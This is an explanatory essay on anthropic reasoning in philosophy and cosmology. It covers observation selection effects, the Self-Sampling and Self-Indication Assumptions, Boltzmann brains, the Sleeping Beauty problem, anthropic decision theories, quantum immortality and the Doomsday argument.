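# Anthropics: reasoning from the fact that you exist

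## What anthropics asks, and the two main rules

Anthropics is the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist, and from where and when they exist. Both philosophers and cosmologists work on it. Its central idea is the observation selection effect, a bias that arises because certain facts had to turn out a particular way for anyone to be able to observe them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002), the book that organised the field, opens with a more ordinary selection effect, an example he credits to the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone catches a hundred fish in a pond, all longer than six inches. The catch is evidence that the pond holds no smaller fish only if the net could have caught them. If small fish can slip through the holes, the catch would look the same whether or not the pond held any.

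An observer's own existence can filter evidence as the net does. Every observer comes from a planet where intelligent life evolved, whether such planets are common or extremely rare, so the fact that it evolved on Earth doesn't show that it evolves easily on planets like Earth. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, an online text of the book's first chapter, extends the example by imagining that humans could ask every intelligent species in the cosmos, by telepathy, whether intelligent life had evolved on its planet. All of them would answer yes, and the humans would still not know how easily it evolves. The evidence does count against the hypothesis that intelligent life is so improbable that it should have arisen nowhere.

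Philosophers usually use "anthropic reasoning" to mean the attempt to detect and correct such biases. Writers on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, use "anthropics" for a wider set of puzzles about self-locating belief, which is belief about who, where or when one is, rather than what the world as a whole is like. They have turned many of these puzzles into questions about what to do. The subject is unrelated to the AI company Anthropic.

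### Carter's two principles

The word comes from the cosmologist Brandon Carter, who wrote *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (1974) in reaction to an exaggerated respect for Copernicus. Humans are not at the centre of the universe, but their situation may still be privileged in some ways, since observers can live only where conditions allow it. Carter later regretted the name, because the reasoning applies to observers of any kind, not just humans.

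Carter's weak anthropic principle is that our location in the universe must be privileged at least as far as our existence as observers requires. "Location" includes location in time, and the main example is the age of the universe. In units where the speed of light, Newton's constant and Planck's constant all equal 1, the age of the universe and the number of protons and neutrons in a typical star are both within a few powers of ten of 10^60. Some physicists had taken such matches as a sign of new physics, such as gravity that changes over time. The physicist Robert Dicke had pointed out in 1961 that no new physics was necessary. The heavy elements that life seems to need could not have formed in a universe much younger than the lifetime of a typical star, and few stars would still be giving out energy in a much older one. Observers should therefore expect to find a universe about as old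 as a star's lifetime, which ordinary stellar physics puts at roughly 10^60 in the same units.

The strong principle is that the universe, including its fundamental constants, must allow observers to exist at some stage. In one of Carter's examples, if the force that binds atomic nuclei were somewhat weaker, hydrogen would be the only element, and presumably there would be no observers. The weak principle, by contrast, restricts only where and when observers find themselves within a given universe. Carter trusted the strong principle less. Its predictions become explanations only if there are many universes with different constants and observers see the habitable ones. He would have preferred to derive the constants from a deeper theory.

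Neither principle contains any probabilities. Suppose a theory places a billion observers in one region of space, ten in another and none in a third. The weak principle excludes the third region but gives no odds between the other two. *Anthropic Principles*, the third chapter of Bostrom's book, criticizes Carter for telling people to take account of their privileged location without explaining how. Carter had recognized part of this problem in 1974, when he wrote that a claim about what holds in "most" universes with observers would require a probability measure over the whole ensemble. Thirty years later, his *Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* described the principle itself as a prescription for assigning prior probabilities. By then other writers had made the term very confusing. Bostrom counted more than thirty "anthropic principles" in the literature, some with no connection to selection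 effects.

### Why a large universe needs a rule

Bostrom wanted a quantitative rule because of a problem about evidence. Black holes emit radiation at random, so each has a tiny but non-zero chance of emitting any given object, including a human brain in the middle of any given experience. In a universe with infinitely many black holes, every such brain appears somewhere. Random collisions in a cloud of gas would also produce such brains. Bostrom calls a universe a "Big World" if it is large and random enough to contain every possible human observation, and many current cosmological theories imply that we live in one.

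Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, derives the consequence from Bayes' theorem. Let T be a theory, B the assumption that we live in a Big World, and E the statement that someone makes a certain observation. Then

P(T | E and B) = P(T | B) × P(E | T and B) / P(E | B).

In a Big World someone makes every observation whether or not T is true, so P(E | T and B) and P(E | B) are both close to 1. The fraction is then about 1, and the observation leaves the credence in T unchanged. For example, astronomers measure the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. A rival theory on which the true figure is 3.1 degrees also implies that someone somewhere gets a reading of 2.7, so the measurement gives no reason to prefer the correct theory. The derivation doesn't depend on anything specific to cosmology, so the same would hold for every empirical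 question.

Bostrom treats this conclusion as absurd and traces the fault to how the argument describes the evidence. The argument uses only the fact that someone has read 2.7 degrees, but astronomers also know that they themselves have. If the true figure is 2.7, nearly all observers who look will read 2.7. If it is 3.1, only a tiny fraction will, through illusion or freak circumstance. People who reason as if they were random observers can use those fractions as probabilities. If the fraction is nearly one on the first theory and one in a billion on the second, the reading favours the first by about a billion to one. Insisting that people's observations are mostly accurate would not fix the original argument, because a process that can produce a brain can also produce a working instrument in front of it, so accurate observations of every local kind will occur as well.

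This is Bostrom's main argument for the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), the rule that you should reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers in your reference class who actually exist. Your reference class is the set of observers you count yourself among when applying this rule.

### Boltzmann brains and the measure problem

The repair works only if deluded observers are rare, and modern cosmology has put that in doubt. A Boltzmann brain, named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, is matter that chance has briefly assembled into a brain with false memories. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, explains how such brains could outnumber all other observers. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, which gives even empty space a slight temperature. Long after the last stars have burned out, that temperature will occasionally produce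 a Boltzmann brain. Ordinary observers live only near the beginning of the universe, but these brains can keep forming forever, so on a straightforward count a random observer is almost certainly a Boltzmann brain.

*Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality* (2025) points out that the same problem arises without other universes, because the standard model of our own has an infinite future. Cosmologists usually reject any model in which Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers. A person who concluded from physics that they were a Boltzmann brain would have no reason to trust their memories of physics. The physicist Sean Carroll calls this cognitive instability. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) estimates how many Boltzmann brains each cycle of an oscillating universe would produce, and derives an upper limit on the cycle's length by requiring that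 ordinary observers outnumber them.

Others think the test rests on a mistake. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that without some prior preference for orderly patterns, people would have to conclude that they were probably Boltzmann brains, even in a universe that contained none. Given a suitable preference, they would draw ordinary inferences even in a universe full of Boltzmann brains, so the number of brains a model predicts is not evidence against it. *Realism about the external world* (2026) argues that you are a "self state", a pattern that the matter in either an ordinary observer or a Boltzmann brain can represent, rather than one of those two things. On this view, the useful question is whether your next experiences will be normal or your surroundings will disintegrate. Both objections apply to more than Boltzmann brains, because they challenge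 setting credences by counting observers, which SSA depends on.

Counting is also difficult when the numbers are infinite. If there are infinitely many ordinary observers and infinitely many Boltzmann brains, the share of brains depends on the order in which we list them. If we put one brain after each ordinary observer, half the list is brains, but if we put 999 brains after each, the same individuals make a list that is 99.9 per cent brains. Physicists call the search for a correct way to take such proportions the measure problem.

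It matters because one of the best-known successes of anthropic reasoning depends on a proportion. In 1987, as Janssen recounts, the physicist Steven Weinberg calculated how large the cosmological constant, a tendency of empty space to expand, could be before it prevented galaxies from forming. His limit was about 10^118 times smaller than the natural scale of the theory. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe was accelerating, and the value they measured is within a factor of about 100 of Weinberg's limit. A multiverse in which the constant varies between regions would account for this if our region is typical of those with galaxies, but a measure is needed to define "typical".

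Cosmologists have not agreed on a rule for counting. Most proposals count everything inside a boundary and then let the boundary grow. According to *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026), the choice of boundary is arbitrary, and the leading candidates give widely varying predictions. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) describes the problem as open but says most approaches reach similar conclusions. In its models, however, every region of space ends up in the same physical state. The paper acknowledges that the problem is worse where regions end up in different states, as they would in the multiverse that Weinberg's argument needs.

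Huang (2026), in *Falsifiable anthropic model from the string landscape*, weights each possible universe by the length of time during which observers could exist in it, rather than by the number of observers. Even for our own species, Huang notes, it is unclear whether to count cosmologists, living people or everyone in history. In a model where every universe eventually collapses, this weighting gives observers about a 40 per cent chance of finding that matter makes up between a tenth and nine-tenths of their universe's energy, as it does in ours. Huang claims only that the weighting produces predictions that observation could refute, not that it is better than the alternatives.

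### Two rules and one coin

With finite numbers of observers, the measure problem goes away, and the disagreement about which rule to use is easier to see. The chief rival to SSA is the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), under which you reason as if you were randomly drawn from all the observers who *might* exist. SIA favours worlds with more observers in your situation.

Both rules start from a prior credence in each possible world and adjust it. For a given world, let *n* be the number of observers whose situation you cannot tell apart from your own, and *r* the number of observers in your reference class. Under SSA, you multiply the prior by *n*/*r*, the share of the class who are in your situation. Under SIA, you multiply it by *n* alone. Under both rules, you then rescale the results to add up to one.

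Now suppose a fair coin determines how many people come into existence. If it lands heads, there is one person, in a white room. If it lands tails, there are a million, each in an identical white room. You wake in a white room and know all this. What is your credence in heads?

Under SSA, with people as the reference class, the credence in heads is 1/2. Everyone in both worlds is in your situation, so *n*/*r* is 1 in each. You were certain to wake in a white room however the coin fell, so you learn nothing about the coin from waking there. Under SIA, the weights are 1/2 × 1 for heads and 1/2 × 1,000,000 for tails, so the credence in heads is 1/(1 + 1,000,000), or 1 in 1,000,001. Your existence is evidence for tails under SIA because you might never have existed, and you had a million chances to exist in the tails world, compared with one in the heads world.

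Neither rule requires a physical lottery that assigns lives to people. Bostrom criticized an earlier principle of the astrophysicist Richard Gott because its wording suggested such a lottery, and he presented SSA purely as a method for assigning credences. The difference between the rules also underlies the "halfer" and "thirder" answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a sleeper does not know how many times she has woken.

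"SIA" can mean different things in older and newer work. The philosopher Dennis Dieks suggested the idea behind it in 1992, as a reply to the Doomsday argument, which uses SSA to infer that humanity will probably end sooner than other evidence suggests. Bostrom later named the idea and defined it as an extra premise that one could add to SSA, that your existence favours worlds with more observers. In the notation above, the extra premise multiplies the prior by *r* and SSA multiplies it by *n*/*r*, so together they multiply it by *n*. Most writers now use "SIA" for what Bostrom called SSA and SIA combined.

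### The standard difficulty with each rule

The trouble with SSA is that its answer depends on the choice of reference class, *r*. Suppose heads produces one human in a white room and three gorillas on an island, while tails produces four humans in white rooms. You find that you are a human in a white room. If the reference class is human beings, you were certain to find this on either outcome, so your credence in heads is 1/2. If the class also includes gorillas, only a quarter of its members would be in your position on heads, but all of them would be on tails, so your credence drops to 1/5, even though the coin and the room are the same. SIA gives 1/5 whether or not the gorillas are included, because it weights each outcome by the number of humans in white rooms, which is one on heads and four on tails.

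Restricting the class to observers in exactly your situation doesn't work, because *n* and *r* would always be equal, *n*/*r* would always be 1, and no observation could shift any credence. The astronomer who reads 2.7 degrees would belong to a class containing only people who read 2.7 degrees, which would bring back the problem SSA was meant to solve. The class has to be wider, but there is no agreed principle for how much wider. Bostrom rejects the narrowest class and raises the possibility that the choice is partly subjective. That is a serious concession for a rule meant to connect theories to data, although it matters less where every reasonable class gives nearly the same answer, as with the temperature reading.

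SIA avoids reference classes but faces the objection in Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment, which the LessWrong post *Anthropic reasoning intro notes on Bostrom* reproduces. In the year 2100, physicists have two remaining candidates for a final theory, equally supported by the evidence. The first theory implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the second a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary. The second theory has a trillion times as many observers who might be us, so by SIA it is a trillion times as likely to be true. Even if the experiment favoured the first theory by a thousand to one, the philosopher would still favour the second by a billion to one.

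Many people think this is reason enough to reject SIA. Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *SIA > SSA, part 4*, agrees that the result is bad but is inclined to accept it, calling it a "good bullet" to bite. He compares it to population ethics, where some philosophers accept that a vast population of lives barely worth living could be better than a small happy one, because every theory that avoids this conclusion seems to have worse ones. Accepting the philosopher's bet likewise lets us keep a simple rule with no reference classes. Carlsmith also observes that the bet is the coin toss on a larger scale. Anyone who thinks that waking in the white room is evidence for tails has already accepted the reasoning, and would need grounds for abandoning it when the numbers are larger or the subject is physics.

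SSA can also lead to bets of this size. Suppose both theories place Earth at the recognisable centre of the universe and differ only in how many observers live elsewhere and know that they do. Both theories then contain the same number of observers who might be us, so a follower of SIA waits for the experiment. A follower of SSA whose reference class includes all observers bets a trillion to one on the smaller universe. The Presumptuous Philosopher is therefore a poor reason to prefer SSA, though this doesn't make the original bet more attractive.

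SIA fares worse when the number of observers is infinite. Because SIA always gives more weight to more observers, a follower who gives any credence to a universe with infinitely many people in our situation must become certain that the universe is like that. SIA then offers no clear way to choose among infinite universes. For example, if a coin toss creates one infinite set of copies of you on heads and two on tails, there is no obvious ratio to update on. Carlsmith concedes this but replies that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, also fails in infinite cases and is still useful elsewhere.

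## Sleeping Beauty: what to believe and what to do

The Sleeping Beauty problem replaces the people in white rooms with one person who may wake more than once. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. The wakings all feel the same, and nobody tells her what day it is. She knows the whole plan in advance. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be?

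Versions of the puzzle were already circulating when the philosopher Adam Elga gave it this form in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) and argued that the answer is 1/3. People who agree with him are called thirders, and those who answer 1/2 are called halfers. Winkler, in *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*, counts about a hundred articles on the puzzle.

### One third or one half

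When Beauty wakes, she could be in any of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. Elga compares them in pairs. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, Monday and Tuesday would still feel exactly alike, so she should think them equally likely. She should therefore also give the two tails situations equal credence before she learns this.

Now suppose she learned instead that it is Monday. The researchers wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could toss it afterwards, and Elga argues that the timing shouldn't affect her credence. If the fair coin hadn't been tossed yet, her credence in heads should be 1/2. So heads-and-Monday is as likely as tails-and-Monday. All three situations are therefore equally likely, and only one of them involves heads, so the answer is 1/3.

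On Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2, but she was certain that it would be 1/3 when she woke on Monday. She learns nothing unexpected in between, and the researchers have not yet given her the drug. This conflicts with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, under which someone who knows what they will rationally believe tomorrow, without new information, should believe it today. Elga concludes that the principle is false. On his account, what day it is has become relevant to how the coin landed. Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 assuming it is Monday and 0 assuming it is Tuesday, and she thinks Monday is twice as likely as Tuesday, so her overall credence is 1/3.

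David Lewis, replying to Elga in 2001, kept the premise that Elga had given up. Only new evidence should change a credence, and Beauty always knew she would wake, so her credence in heads should still be 1/2. The two tails situations then get 1/4 each. Lewis's difficulty comes when the researchers tell her that it is Monday. That rules out tails-and-Tuesday, and her credence in heads rises to

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

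If the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, Beauty is now two-thirds confident that a fair coin that hasn't been tossed yet will land heads. Lewis accepted this result because he thought learning the day gives her unusual evidence about the future. Other halfers say her confidence should be 1/2 before and after she learns the day, but they have to give up the standard rule for updating on evidence.

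If each waking counts as an observer, SIA gives heads a probability of 1/3, because tails has twice as many wakings. SSA gives 1/2 if the reference class contains only the wakings in the experiment.

Repeating the experiment doesn't settle the matter, because the disagreement is about whether to count wakings or runs. In a thousand runs, there would be about 500 wakings after heads and 1,000 after tails, so heads would be the right answer at about a third of the wakings but in about half of the runs.

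### Why betting does not settle it

Philosophers often measure a credence by the bets a person would accept. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Stuart Armstrong (2017) supposes that at each waking Beauty may buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The most she should pay depends on both her credence in heads and how she thinks about her other waking. If the coin landed tails, she faces the same choice twice with the same information, so she will presumably decide the same way both times.

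Under causal decision theory, you count only what your act causes. Buying a coupon on Monday doesn't cause Beauty to buy one on Tuesday, so she counts one coupon. Under evidential decision theory, you count whatever your act is evidence for. Buying a coupon now is strong evidence that she also buys one at the other waking, so she counts two coupons if the coin landed tails. Suppose she cares equally about money won at either waking, and let the price be *x*. The expected gains are:

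- SSA with causal decision theory: 1/2 × (1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x* = 1/2 − *x*
- SIA with causal decision theory: 2/3 × (1 − *x*) − 1/3 × *x* = 2/3 − *x*
- SSA with evidential decision theory: 1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x* = 1 − 3*x*/2
- SIA with evidential decision theory: 2/3 × 2(1 − *x*) − 1/3 × *x* = 4/3 − 5*x*/3

She should buy whenever the gain is positive, which gives these maximum prices:

| | Causal | Evidential |
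|---|---|---|
| SSA (heads 1/2) | £1/2 | £2/3 |
| SIA (heads 1/3) | £2/3 | £4/5 |

If Beauty will pay up to £2/3 for a coupon, an onlooker can't tell whether she is a thirder who counts one coupon or a halfer who counts two.

On Sunday, when Beauty has no uncertainty about which waking it is, a plan to buy is worth 1 − 3*x*/2, so the break-even price is £2/3. A follower of both SIA and evidential decision theory pays too much by this standard, because she counts the extra waking twice, once in her credence and once in her winnings. At £0.75, she expects on waking to gain about 8p. Judged from Sunday, she has an even chance of losing 75p or gaining 50p, an average loss of 12.5p.

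The same double counting can occur without a sleeping drug. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (Anthony DiGiovanni, 2024) quotes an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. You think a mathematical statement is 50 per cent likely to be true, and a calculator that is 99 per cent reliable tells you that it is. It seems clear that you should bet at 99 to 1. But suppose the universe contains many copies of you, each with a calculator. If the statement is true, 99 times as many copies see "true" as when it is false. Under SIA, that gives you odds of 99 to 1. Under evidential decision theory, you also count 99 times as many winning bets, so you would bet at 9,801 to 1.

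An opponent can exploit the mismatch. In a scheme that DiGiovanni takes from the philosopher R. Briggs, the opponent offers Beauty a bet on Sunday that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each waking, the opponent offers her another that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. A few cents added in her favour make every bet look worth taking. If the coin lands heads, she wins $15 and loses $20. If it lands tails, she loses $15 and wins $5 twice. Either way, she loses almost $5. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and many philosophers treat vulnerability to one as a sign of irrationality.

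DiGiovanni disagrees. If Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, evidential decision theory recommends committing to take only the first bet, which avoids the certain loss. If she hasn't bound herself, she no longer decides from Sunday's point of view when she wakes. She has reason to think tails more likely, and her choice is evidence about what she does at the other waking. DiGiovanni sees no mistake in acting on both considerations, even though taking both bets guarantees a loss, because Beauty is no longer choosing between combinations of bets.

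The post also questions what a Dutch book could show about belief. This one works only if Beauty follows evidential decision theory and cares about the money she wins at her other waking. It would be strange if her credence about a coin had to change whenever she became more selfish or changed her mind about decision theory. And in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2017) constructs a variant in which evidential decision theorists lose money whether they are halfers or thirders.

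This is a good defence of Beauty's beliefs, but it leaves her with plans that conflict with her own later decisions. In the comments on DiGiovanni's post, the LessWrong writer Wei Dai argues that agents who foresee such conflicts will modify themselves to stop updating this way. Almost all later agents would then descend from ones that had stopped, which would be odd if updating were correct. DiGiovanni replies that those agents are bound by their predecessors' choices, and that someone with no such predecessor has no reason to imitate them.

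### Choosing a policy instead of a credence

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), by Wei Dai, had already proposed a theory in which the conflict never arises, later known as updateless decision theory (UDT). UDT treats you as a decision algorithm, a program that receives an input containing all its memories and sensory data and returns an output. You have a weighted list of the ways the universe might be, each described as a program. You find every place where one of these programs runs your algorithm on this input, work out what would follow from each possible output, and return the output with the best weighted result.

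Your output goes to all of those places, so you never need to ask which one you are in. In Beauty's case, the heads program and the tails program each have a weight of 1/2. The heads program runs her decision once, and the tails program runs it twice. Buying at price *x* is therefore worth 1 − 3*x*/2, and she pays up to £2/3. She needs only her initial credence of 1/2 about the coin, and no credence about what day it is.

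Choosing the best policy often leads to ordinary updating. In one of Dai's examples, an urn contains five red and five white balls, and an algorithm must state the probability of red before each draw. The policy with the best average score is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, as someone updating on the earlier draws would.

The results differ in another example, called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Suppose the coin has landed heads. A follower of UDT pays, because the policy of paying had an expected value of 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950 before the toss. DiGiovanni would commit to paying if given the chance beforehand, but would refuse if the request came before any chance to commit. To stay consistent, a follower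 of UDT must sometimes give up money for the sake of a possibility they know did not happen.

### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) applies the updateless approach to puzzles like Beauty's. It uses the agent's values and the probabilities an outsider would assign to each world, but assigns no probabilities to who the agent is or what time it is. Its results for identical agents rest on three principles.

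The first assumption is consistency over time. An agent can commit herself to a future decision unless her later self forgets the commitment or has different preferences, so Beauty can decide on Sunday what she will do on waking. The second is that outside details are irrelevant. Two problems with the same agents, choices, outcomes and probabilities should get the same decisions, however each problem came about. This covers versions with no Sunday, in which a machine creates one or two people. The third is that inside details are irrelevant. If two situations allow the same combinations of decisions, with the same value to each agent, the agents should decide alike in both. Armstrong needs this assumption only for selfish agents, and it is the most open to dispute, since a causal decision theorist could object that it brings in evidential reasoning.

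How much Beauty will pay now depends on what she values. If she cares about the total welfare of everyone, a gain on tails counts twice, because she receives it at both wakings. The plan is then worth 1 − 3*x*/2, and she pays up to £2/3. If she cares about average welfare across her wakings, the two gains of 1 − *x* on tails average to 1 − *x*. The plan is then worth 1/2 − *x*, and she pays up to £1/2. She bets like a thirder in the first case and like a halfer in the second, without taking a side on the probability.

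Average welfare also reproduces SSA's problem with reference classes. Beauty's bets depend on whom she includes in the average, just as her credences under SSA depend on the reference class. If she includes one other person, her maximum price rises to £4/7 (about 57p), and if she includes a hundred, it rises to about 66p, close to the price under total welfare.

Selfishness turns out to have two meanings. Suppose the machine creates either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White on heads, with equal chances, and both of them on tails. They are identical except for their names. If Beauty is *physically* selfish, she values only the particular person she is, and a heads world containing only Snow White is worth nothing to her. The three possibilities have probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so the coupon is worth

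1/4 × (−*x*) + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × (1 − *x*) = 1/2 − 3*x*/4,

and she pays up to £2/3. If she is *psychologically* selfish, she cares about whichever person exists on heads, since that person is mentally identical to her, but only about herself on tails. The zero becomes −*x*, the total becomes 1/2 − *x*, and she pays up to £1/2.

Armstrong extends the theory to agents who are not identical by defining a linking, which is a restriction on the combinations of decisions two agents can reach. A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make it true. For two identical agents, "we will choose alike" is self-confirming, while "we will choose differently" is not, because both would reason from it to the same choice. An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same, and then maximises expected utility on that basis. Suppose each of two agents has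 a 50 per cent chance of valuing the coupon at 5p more than its face value. They can still count on choosing alike at prices below about 67p or above about 72p. Between those prices neither buys, provided they don't assume in advance that they will choose alike. Armstrong concedes that the theory is incomplete here, because agents with different interests also need an agreed way to divide what they gain by cooperating.

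### The Presumptuous Philosopher again

Armstrong then applies ADT to the philosopher who is sure, without an experiment, that we live in the universe with more observers. Here the larger universe contains a trillion trillion copies of the philosopher and the smaller contains one. If he cares about total welfare, he will bet on the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one. He no longer needs a strange belief about physics to do so, because if he is right, a trillion trillion philosophers collect their winnings, and he values every win.

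According to Armstrong, a selfish philosopher bets at even odds because he gains only his own winnings in either universe. This holds if he is psychologically selfish. A physically selfish philosopher would be much more likely to exist in the larger universe and would assign no value to a smaller one without him, so he would bet like the altruist. Armstrong writes only "selfish" in this passage, but his own calculation for Beauty requires the distinction.

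A physicist might object that this changes the subject, because the number of observers in the universe is a matter of fact and physicists want to know that number, not how an altruist should bet on it. ADT also seems to move the puzzle into ethics without solving it. To know which kind of selfish person she is, Beauty has to decide whether the person who wakes in the heads world would have been her, a question close to the one that made the original problem hard.

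Armstrong replies that the usual reasons for thinking there is a single correct credence fail in these cases. Long-run frequencies depend on whether we count wakings or runs, and Dutch books depend on how much the copies care about one another. On selfishness, he would start with what an agent cares about and derive a useful notion of identity from that, so two agents could define identity differently without either being mistaken.

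Decisions under ADT still depend on evidence. Suppose the rival theories about the temperature of space imply equally large populations. A policy for people who measure 2.7 degrees affects about a billion times as many people if the true figure is 2.7, so an agent who cares about total or average welfare will act as if it is. This recovers much of what Bostrom wanted from SSA. Armstrong's reply is persuasive for Beauty, who already knows every relevant fact except the coin and the day. It is less satisfying for the size of the universe, because two people with the same evidence can bet at very different odds, and a physicist can't learn from either bet how likely the larger universe is.

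### What should you expect to see?

Selfish preferences are a problem for UDT as well, because people usually express them as hopes and fears about what they will experience. Dai gives an example in a comment on *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong. If you expect to be tortured in an hour, should you make as many copies of yourself as possible who won't be tortured, so that you can expect to be one of them? UDT does not use such expectations, and Dai sees no obvious way to translate them into preferences about what happens in the world.

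Yudkowsky's post turns the difficulty into a method for winning the lottery. You are a conscious computer program with a one-in-a-billion ticket, and you suspend yourself before the draw. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of you, wakes them for ten seconds to see the result, and merges them back into one. If it loses, you wake up without being copied. The draw is a quantum event, which in many-worlds physics means every ticket wins in some branch of reality. If a trillion copies have a trillion times as much experience as one, the weight of winning relative to losing is a trillion divided by a billion, so you should expect, at odds of a thousand to one, to wake up and see that you have won.

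One response is to accept this. You would then have what Yudkowsky calls "anthropic psychic powers", meaning you could use some computing power to steer your own future into the branches you liked, and nobody else could detect it. Yudkowsky was reluctant to believe that.

Bostrom suggested a second response, which is to expect to have won after five seconds but to have lost after fifteen, when the copies have merged. But anyone who has won after five seconds will still have won after fifteen, so the two expectations break the ordinary rule for combining conditional probabilities. They look less strange given that the thirder's answer also changes between Sunday and Monday. A copy who has just woken, and who knows how many others there would be after a win, could reasonably think that a win was likely, but it doesn't follow that the person about to be suspended should expect a win.

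The third response is to deny that there is any fact about which future person you will be. Tomorrow there will be someone with Yudkowsky's memories and there will be Britney Spears, but no thread of experience connects either to today's Yudkowsky, so the question of what you will see has no answer. Yudkowsky couldn't accept this, and doubted that caring about your own future experiences is incoherent. He thought a truly selfish person still could not jump off a cliff and take comfort in knowing that somebody else would hit the ground. He granted that evolution might explain this intuition, but that felt to him like a "fake reduction" because it left him just as confused about what it is for a physical process to experience anything.

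You could also say that identical copies add no experience. But in a universe large enough to contain every possible experience, ordinary experiences would then count for no more than those of Boltzmann brains. The trick might also still work if each copy saw a slightly different scene and forgot the difference before merging. Another possibility comes from quantum mechanics, where branching divides a fixed total weight, called measure, and merging adds the parts back together. A trillion quantum branches together have no more measure than the one they came from, so the lottery trick fails. Yudkowsky found this remarkable but saw no way to apply the same rule to computer programs, which can gain or lose processors. Twelve years later, Dai reported no significant progress on the problem.

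Quantum immortality is like the lottery trick, except that it removes losers instead of adding winners. Suppose a machine will kill you instantly unless your ticket wins. In many-worlds physics, you win in some branch and die in the others. If you should expect only what some future self will experience, you should expect to win. The same reasoning applies to any danger that you survive in at least one branch, so it implies that you should expect never to die.

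The main objection is that this ignores measure. If a quantum device has a 50 per cent chance of killing you each time you use it, then after ten uses the branches in which you are alive have 1/1,024 of the original measure. The argument treats those branches as your whole future. You will never experience being dead, but that would also be true if there were only one world, and nobody would conclude from it that they would live forever. Surviving in some branch also does not mean surviving in good health, since an injury that usually kills may leave the rare survivor badly hurt. Someone who chooses policies by their effects across all the branches will count a death in any branch as a loss to the person and to their family and plans. The device would appeal only to someone who gave no weight to the branches in which they die.

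## The Doomsday argument and the silent sky

The Doomsday argument applies SSA to a person's birth rank, their position in the order of all human births. Carter thought of it but did not publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie first published it in 1989. Its conclusion is that humanity will probably end sooner than the ordinary evidence about asteroids, wars and diseases suggests.

### Birth rank as evidence

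The reasoning is easiest to follow with two urns. One holds ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You toss a coin to pick an urn, draw a ball at random and get number 7. The chance of drawing a 7 was 1 in 10 from the small urn and 1 in a million from the large one, so you should now be 99.999 per cent sure that you picked the small urn.

In *The Doomsday Argument*, the sixth chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom does the same calculation for people. Suppose there will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans in all, and the ordinary evidence gives you a credence of 5 per cent in the smaller total. Your birth rank is about 60 billion, which fits both totals. Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, your chance of having any particular rank is 1 divided by the total. Bayes' theorem then gives

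P(200 billion | your rank) = (0.05 / 200 billion) / (0.05 / 200 billion + 0.95 / 200 trillion) ≈ 0.98.

The larger total is a thousand times the smaller, so your rank is a thousand times more likely if the smaller total is correct, whatever your prior was. Someone who started with a credence of 0.1 per cent in the smaller total would end at about 50 per cent. Leslie therefore claimed only that the risk is higher than people think. Since the prior depends partly on what people do about the dangers, he took the argument as a reason to do more about them.

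Gott's version, in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), uses elapsed time and no prior. If you come across something at a random moment in its life, there is a 95 per cent chance that you are in the middle 95 per cent of that life. At the start of this stretch, 2.5 per cent has passed and 97.5 per cent remains, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the end, the future is 1/39 as long as the past. Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. By his rule, there was a 95 per cent chance that it would last between about eleven weeks and 312 years more, and it fell twenty years later. Our species is about 200,000 years old, so Gott's limits on its total lifetime are 0.2 million and 8 million years.

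Bostrom rejects this version because it leaves out everything else people know. Stonehenge is nearly 4,000 years old, so by Gott's rule it will almost certainly last another century, but a terrorist who is ready to blow it up tonight shouldn't believe that. The rule also doesn't account for a selection effect, since long-lasting things are more likely to be there when somebody looks. The physicist Carlton Caves, who arrived at both objections independently, concluded in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that the rule has "a grain of truth" but lacks the universal predictive power Gott saw in it. Leslie's version avoids both objections because it starts from a prior and depends on SSA.

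### What SIA removes and what SSA costs

Under SIA the shift disappears. Before you consider your birth rank, your existence is evidence that multiplies the prior for each total by the number of people in it, so your credence in the smaller total drops from 5 per cent to about 1 in 19,000. Learning your rank then favours the smaller total by a thousand to one, which brings your credence back to exactly 5 per cent. More directly, exactly one person has your birth rank under either total, so the number of people who might be you is the same and SIA leaves the prior unchanged.

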